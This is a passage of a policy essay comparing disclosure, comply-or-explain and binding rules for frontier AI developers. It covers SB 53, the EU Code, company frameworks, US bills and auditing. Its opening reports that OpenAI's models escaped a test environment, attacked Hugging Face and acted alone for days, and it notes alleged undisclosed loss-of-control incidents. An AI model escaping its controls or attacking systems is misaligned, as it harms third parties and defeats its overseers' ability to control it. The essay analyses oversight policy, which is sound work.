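The argument about autonomy resumed in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. In a second article, published on 25 July, Nolan reported that the models had apparently acted alone for days. Johnston asked where the missing safeguards were now. The attack shows how quickly a reason based on what a model can't do may stop being valid, but it does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, because the models involved were newer.

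Johnston and others also thought the attack met the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about this and promised a technical report instead. Johnston admitted that the wording left room for dispute. One route to the Critical level requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were severe enough.

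OpenAI acted more firmly over its next model, Astra. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that Astra might be Critical. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed the rating and called Astra the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI therefore seems not to have considered the models in the July attack Critical, though it would have been more helpful to explain why.

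Whether this was the promised halt is debatable, because some Astra training continued under the new security rules. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards by then, which is all the framework required. Either way, the company slowed down, accepted a large cost, and published dates and figures. A framework that a developer writes and can interpret freely may still influence what the developer does, particularly a month after an attack that made headlines.

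On 16 November the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its title page does not cite SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public.

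If that allegation is true, the gap is more serious than a badly worded explanation, because the public had no way to count OpenAI's incidents and a reader of the 27 could not have suspected the rest.

### How the reasons compare

The table grades each company's public reasons on the same three questions. The grades are rough, and a stricter grader might lower a few.

| Company and decision | Is the reason specific to its situation? | Does it describe an alternative? | Can outsiders check it? |
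|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, not signing the EU Code | No | No | Hardly, because it named no measure |
| xAI, signing one chapter | Partly, because it named copyright | No | Partly, by comparing the chapter with the law |
| xAI, releasing Grok Code Fast 1 | Yes, the model was for coding | No | Yes, though the limit had no stated exception for coding |
| Google, updating Deep Think | Yes, it ran on a model already evaluated | Yes, further evaluations | No, because only Google knew which model it was |
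| OpenAI, releasing GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes, the model lacked autonomy | Yes, monitoring after the fact | The wording yes, the autonomy only in part |

Companies have given better reasons for particular releases than for rejecting the Code. This may be because each release involved a specific promise and, in Google's case, because somebody asked for an explanation. One decision is also easier to explain than an attitude to regulation. But the most specific reasons depended on technical facts that only the developer could know, so they are harder to check than the reasons British investors get when a company's audit committee is one member short.

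Five decisions can't show how often developers depart from their commitments or how well they usually explain those departures. The Midas Project looks for releases where something seems to have gone wrong, and nobody has published a count of the releases that followed the developer's framework without dispute. The British researchers could read every annual report in an index and work out a rate. A similar study of AI companies would have to cover every major release by a dozen or so developers, and need frameworks precise enough for two readers to agree on what counted as a departure.

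### Compliance documents

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written a separate document to satisfy SB 53 and kept their older safety policy beside it.

Shortly before 1 January 2026, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. It defines tiers of model capability and describes how the company assesses and reduces risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy remains in force but is voluntary, and may go beyond the law or "otherwise" differ from it. Gallagher considers the new framework much thinner because it attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers, and complains that the detailed promises are now the ones no court can enforce.

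In February 2026, Anthropic then dropped the central commitment of its voluntary policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, cited "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities that would trigger a slowdown, though he added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

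Those are real reasons, and Karnofsky's is unusually frank. But they apply to any developer with competitors, so they would justify dropping almost any burdensome promise. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification when it materially changes the framework mandated by the law, but Anthropic had placed this promise outside that framework. Two months before dropping the promise, Anthropic had written that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, but the law had little to do with Anthropic's openness about dropping this one.

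OpenAI followed on 28 May with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 20-page document that serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new document maps the company's practice to both SB 53 and the Code. Its second and third tiers for cyberattacks, for instance, are almost word for word the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework.

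The new document keeps the two tiers but attaches no specific safeguards to either. Its general rule is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. It omits the misalignment entry that caused the February dispute and the promise to halt development at the Critical level. If a similar dispute arose now, critics could still quote the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI could reply that its legal framework contains no such promise. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might still apply to the older document.

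The Frontier Governance Framework also has no list of departures from the Code. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with reasons for material updates, review the document every year, and draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the Code. It does not promise to publish the failures or the plan.

Some passages come close to describing a departure without calling it one. The Code includes harmful manipulation, such as large campaigns to distort public opinion, among the risks that signatories to the safety chapter must assess. OpenAI writes that its work on this risk is at an early stage and that monitoring models after release may address it better than testing them beforehand. That gives a reason and an alternative, but no date by which the method will be ready. On outside evaluators, OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek independent input, while the Code requires it unless one of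 two exceptions applies. OpenAI may well do more in practice, since the AI Office receives a fuller version. A member of the public would have to compare the Code with OpenAI's 20-page document to notice the difference, which the document doesn't explain.

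## The arguments for disclosure only, a duty to explain, and binding rules in frontier AI

A law could require OpenAI to list the measures in the EU Code that it does not follow and explain why. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether that would help. Some would only require developers to publish their own policies and follow them. Others want a government to write the standards and stop any model that does not meet them.

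### The case for disclosure only

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) makes a good short case for disclosure. Safety practices are still changing, so a law that names particular methods could soon require the wrong ones. A law that makes developers publish their own methods avoids this. It also means that a developer that wants to weaken its policy when competition intensifies has to do so in public.

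Anthropic wanted Congress to pass a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and a system card with each model. The law would also make it illegal to lie about compliance with the framework or to punish employees who raised concerns. As under SB 53, developers would write their own frameworks.

The point about changing practices is strong. A code written three years ago would probably have focused on what a chatbot might tell its user and barely covered models that work alone for days. A developer that had to follow it would have spent its testers' time on the wrong risks.

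Under comply-or-explain, a developer could depart from outdated provisions and explain why. But if a code goes out of date so quickly that most departures are justified, readers will learn to ignore them.

Anthropic's other argument was later tested when the company dropped its voluntary promise to pause development. The change was public, but publicity did not prevent it. A transparency law can damage a developer's reputation if it weakens its commitments, but that damage matters less when competitors are weakening theirs too.

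Disclosure laws are also easier to pass, and a modest law may well protect people better than a stricter bill that fails. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found signs of agreement on published safety frameworks even though the federal government had been opposing state rules on frontier AI. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, September 2026) reported on a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

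Anthropic no longer argues for disclosure alone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company confirmed in October that it had drafted a federal bill that would provide for outside evaluators and give the government limited power to block models.

### The case for a duty to explain

The argument for something between disclosure and detailed rules draws heavily on *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The paper contrasts principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Developers know what a rule requires and regulators can enforce it easily, but it can go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A principle adapts better but is harder to enforce.

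Schuett and colleagues recommended that policymakers start with mandatory principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers meet them, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. They expected more rules to be added over time and thought some requirements could be rules from the start. Developers could not opt out of the principles, so the proposal is closer to "apply and explain" than to "comply or explain", which the British code uses for its provisions. The EU's combination of the AI Act and its Code resembles this proposal.

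They listed seven assumptions behind the recommendation and accepted that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if these were wrong:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing fast.
- Many safety practices are at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
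- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

The first two still look right. For example, none of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI's researchers scored had a good method for setting the maximum acceptable risk, so there was no established practice to turn into a rule. The last probably holds too, since the companies concerned can afford lawyers.

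The argument depends most on the sixth assumption. An AI Office official can ask why a developer's testers had only 30 working days without knowing the ideal number. But judging whether the testers drew out everything the model could do may take as much expertise as designing the test. A regulator with limited expertise, facing companies with opposing incentives, could end up approving any explanation that sounds reasonable. For this reason, Schuett and colleagues asked for close oversight and more capacity. The AI Office still has about a quarter of the safety staff that Pour Demain thinks it will need.

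Explanations could also give rule-writers knowledge they lack. Suppose three developers each explain that they keep their decryption keys in a hardware vault instead of on the chip that the EU Code names. The drafters can add vaults to the Code as an accepted method if they stay secure, or rule them out if a thief gets into one. Under disclosure alone, the drafters would have to work out for themselves which departures from the Code were deliberate and why.

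British drafters learned in this way about chairs on remuneration committees, but it took years, and AI developers may go through several generations of models in that time. Somebody also has to decide when a practice is mature enough to become a rule, and developers have an interest in saying that it isn't yet.

### The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules want someone other than the developer to decide whether a model can be released. Shareholders who accept a poor explanation for a long-serving chair can change their minds at the next annual meeting, but people who catch an engineered disease can't undo the release of the model that helped to make it, and most of them will never have seen the developer's explanation. A fine imposed afterwards may also be far smaller than the damage.

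Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, called for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, with co-signatories including Consumer Reports and Encode. They wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding standards. They cited the summer's incidents, about which they thought developers had not been fully open. If a company controls what the public knows about its failures, a duty to publish more would not change that.

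The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made a narrower case in their November open letter to the European Council, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. As Uuk summarises it, they wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with every further power it has, from evaluating models to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted officials to be able to verify what developers report about their computing power and evaluation results. For risks that cross borders, they asked the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board, an idea from Canada.

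The letter's complaint about self-declaration applies to binding rules as well as to explanations. The AI Act is already binding, and the signatories worry that the Commission has to rely on developers' own statements about whether they comply. A new rule would have the same weakness if developers certified their own compliance.

Three bills now public in the United States would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to stop a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The table also includes Anthropic's October draft, as Bot Mutiny describes it.

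| Proposal | Who tests the models | When the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | If the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous, with emergency orders available almost immediately |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | By refusing the approval that every advanced model would need |
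| Revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | If it is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills relies on developers explaining departures from an outside code. The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would have the government set standards, let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Rep. Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, that the aim was that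 safety should never depend "on a company's promise".

A power to block a release does little if the conditions for using it are too hard to meet. Under Anthropic's draft, the danger would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A government that had to show imminent danger probably could not have acted on the kind of doubt that led OpenAI to rate GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft after the criticism.

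The best argument against the stricter bills is that the government may have too few staff to enforce them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, wrote that a requirement to pass review before release is binding only "in proportion to" the capacity of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. If CAISI has too few staff, it must either approve models without adequate testing or delay all of them. But the institute counted roughly five frontier developers, and suggested that with so few, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

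Time is also a problem. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI went from its first model rated High for cybersecurity to its first rated Critical in about seven months. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that the original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which is quick by Congress's standards. But passing a bill takes much longer, and as of 6 December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills.

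Supporters of binding rules also disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. The Senate negotiators' September draft would have done so, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, and Anthropic's proposal would override some state laws. The three December bills would keep stronger state laws in place, so California could still add a duty to explain on top of a federal standard.

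### How far the corporate model transfers

Almost all the evidence about comply-or-explain comes from companies that answer to shareholders. Shareholders bear most of the losses when a company is badly run, so they have good reason to question a departure from the code that might cost them money, but they bear only part of the losses from an AI accident.

Suppose an outside evaluation would delay a release, cost a developer $200 million in sales, and cut the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000. The catastrophe would wipe out the developer, which is worth $1 trillion, and do $5 trillion of damage to other people. The evaluation is worth $100 million to the shareholders (a ten-thousandth of $1 trillion) and $500 million to everyone else. If the developer skips it and fully explains why, shareholders who read and understand the explanation will agree with the decision. Society loses $400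 million on average, even though comply-or-explain has worked as intended.

Investors who own shares across the whole stock market would also bear some of the $5 trillion through their other companies. If more than a fifth of it fell on those companies, these investors would be better off with the evaluation. But a fund with 600 companies per governance specialist might never make that calculation.

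Some developers also lack shareholders who could act on what they disclose. Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are listed companies, but the founders of Google and Meta hold more than half the votes in their companies. At OpenAI a non-profit foundation appoints the board, and at Anthropic a trust can choose most of the directors, so a stock market listing does not by itself put ordinary investors in charge. Elon Musk controls xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are the most similar to Softcat, but their annual reports are mostly about businesses other than frontier AI. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are in one way a better audience than shareholders, because both are supposed to protect a public mission. They could ask for an explanation of every departure from the EU Code without waiting for a law.

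The codes are also new. Cadbury's committee could recommend separating the chair and chief executive roles because many companies had already tried it. The EU Code dates from July 2025, and parts of it describe methods that developers were still inventing. A departure from such a code is weaker evidence about a developer than a twenty-year tenure is about a board. Waiting for the codes to mature would not solve this, because drafters learn what works partly from companies that try to follow them.

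An outsider is also unlikely to be able to check that a model lacks long-range autonomy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that many of the relevant details are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. Public information seldom includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. A developer with a bad reason can therefore fake a specific technical explanation quite easily, and in the Bayes example readers learned nothing from explanations that were easy to fake.

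Annual explanations also suit company boards better than AI models. A British company explains a departure from the governance code once a year, often months after it began, but the chair in question will probably still be in post. Google updated Deep Think in February and released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. An annual explanation would have covered models that most users had stopped using, and if a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. The EU Code partly addresses this by calling for a report with each model.

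Frequent releases do have the advantage of giving a regulator repeated feedback. If it reads ten explanations a year from the same developer and later learns which were true, it may become more sceptical, as players did in Jin, Luca and Martin's game. The corporate evidence suggests that the biggest weakness of comply-or-explain is that people don't read the explanations. That may be easier to fix in AI than in corporate governance, because a regulator has perhaps a dozen developers to follow.

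### Changes to the design

Several changes to comply-or-explain could make up for these differences, and people have proposed some of them for AI policy in general.

**A regulator that judges the explanations.** A regulator can consider the $500 million that shareholders in the example would ignore, and can order a developer to change course without winning a vote. The AI Office already has this role for developers outside the Code. Such a regulator would not help much if it had to believe whatever the developer wrote. Once it has accepted an explanation, it may also be slow to admit that it was wrong.

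**A public version.** Former employees, rival researchers and business customers know things that officials don't, and they can expose a false claim only if they can read it. Developers object that publication would help thieves, which is a fair concern for some explanations but not others. The hypothetical developer that uses only its own testers could publish that row of its gap analysis in full, including the 30 working days, and share the details of its hardware vault only with the AI Office. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division for audit reports, with summaries for outsiders and full versions for boards and, in some cases, regulators.

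A public version would not have revealed the incidents that OpenAI allegedly left out of its count, but somebody with access to the company's records could have found them.

Brundage and colleagues propose independent auditors with secure access to a developer's models, internal records and staff. The auditors would check the developer's claims and compare its practice with its own policies, the law and the industry's best methods. The British auditors covered by the studies of corporate explanations did far less. An auditor of the kind proposed could have examined OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and the reasoning of the internal experts who agreed.

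The paper describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say the third and fourth are not yet feasible. For now, an audited explanation is therefore more reliable than an unaudited one, but the developer could still have hidden something relevant from the auditor.

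An audit can also become outdated within days, when a developer changes the model or its safeguards. The paper proposes that auditors specify the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions are no longer met. An explanation with such conditions would work like the warranty in Grossman's theory. For example, if OpenAI's reason for omitting a safeguard is that a model can't act alone for long, that explanation should lapse as soon as anyone observes the model doing so.

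Who should pay the auditor is harder to settle. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and an official body to supervise the auditors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, put more faith in competition, calling for a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" in a statement that Capitol Releases republished. Without that accountability, verifiers competing for developers' business would presumably compete on leniency.

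Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. A developer that appoints one in three weeks will probably get something near the first level. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wanted the law to require every developer to have independent monitors working inside the company.

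The FRC asks British companies that depart from its governance code when they intend to comply, and drafters of AI rules could ask developers the same. A deadline set in months would suit AI badly, though, because the model might be obsolete by then. It would make more sense to let a departure last until the developer's next major release, and to require a new explanation and a regulator's agreement to extend it. If the regulator didn't have to agree, a developer could repeat the same excuse for every model.

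Binding rules, with no option to depart and explain, best suit provisions where a mistake can't be undone or where nobody seriously disputes what a developer should do. Prompt reporting of serious incidents, which the EU and both US states already require, is one example, and telling auditors the truth is another. A mandatory pause at the most dangerous capability level is harder to justify, because pausing is expensive and people will argue about whether a model has reached that level. But OpenAI has already promised such a pause in its voluntary policy, and a law would stop it from dropping the promise as Anthropic dropped its own.

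Schuett and colleagues' point about specificity applies to each of these separately. A rule on reporting incidents can be exact now, while a rule on how to test for deception would probably be wrong within a year. The Institute for Security and Technology also thought that liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption, would give a developer's other duties consequences, though nobody had yet turned the idea into a workable standard. Under liability, a developer could still depart from a code and explain why, but it would have to pay if the explanation proved wrong, at least for accidents small enough for the company to survive.
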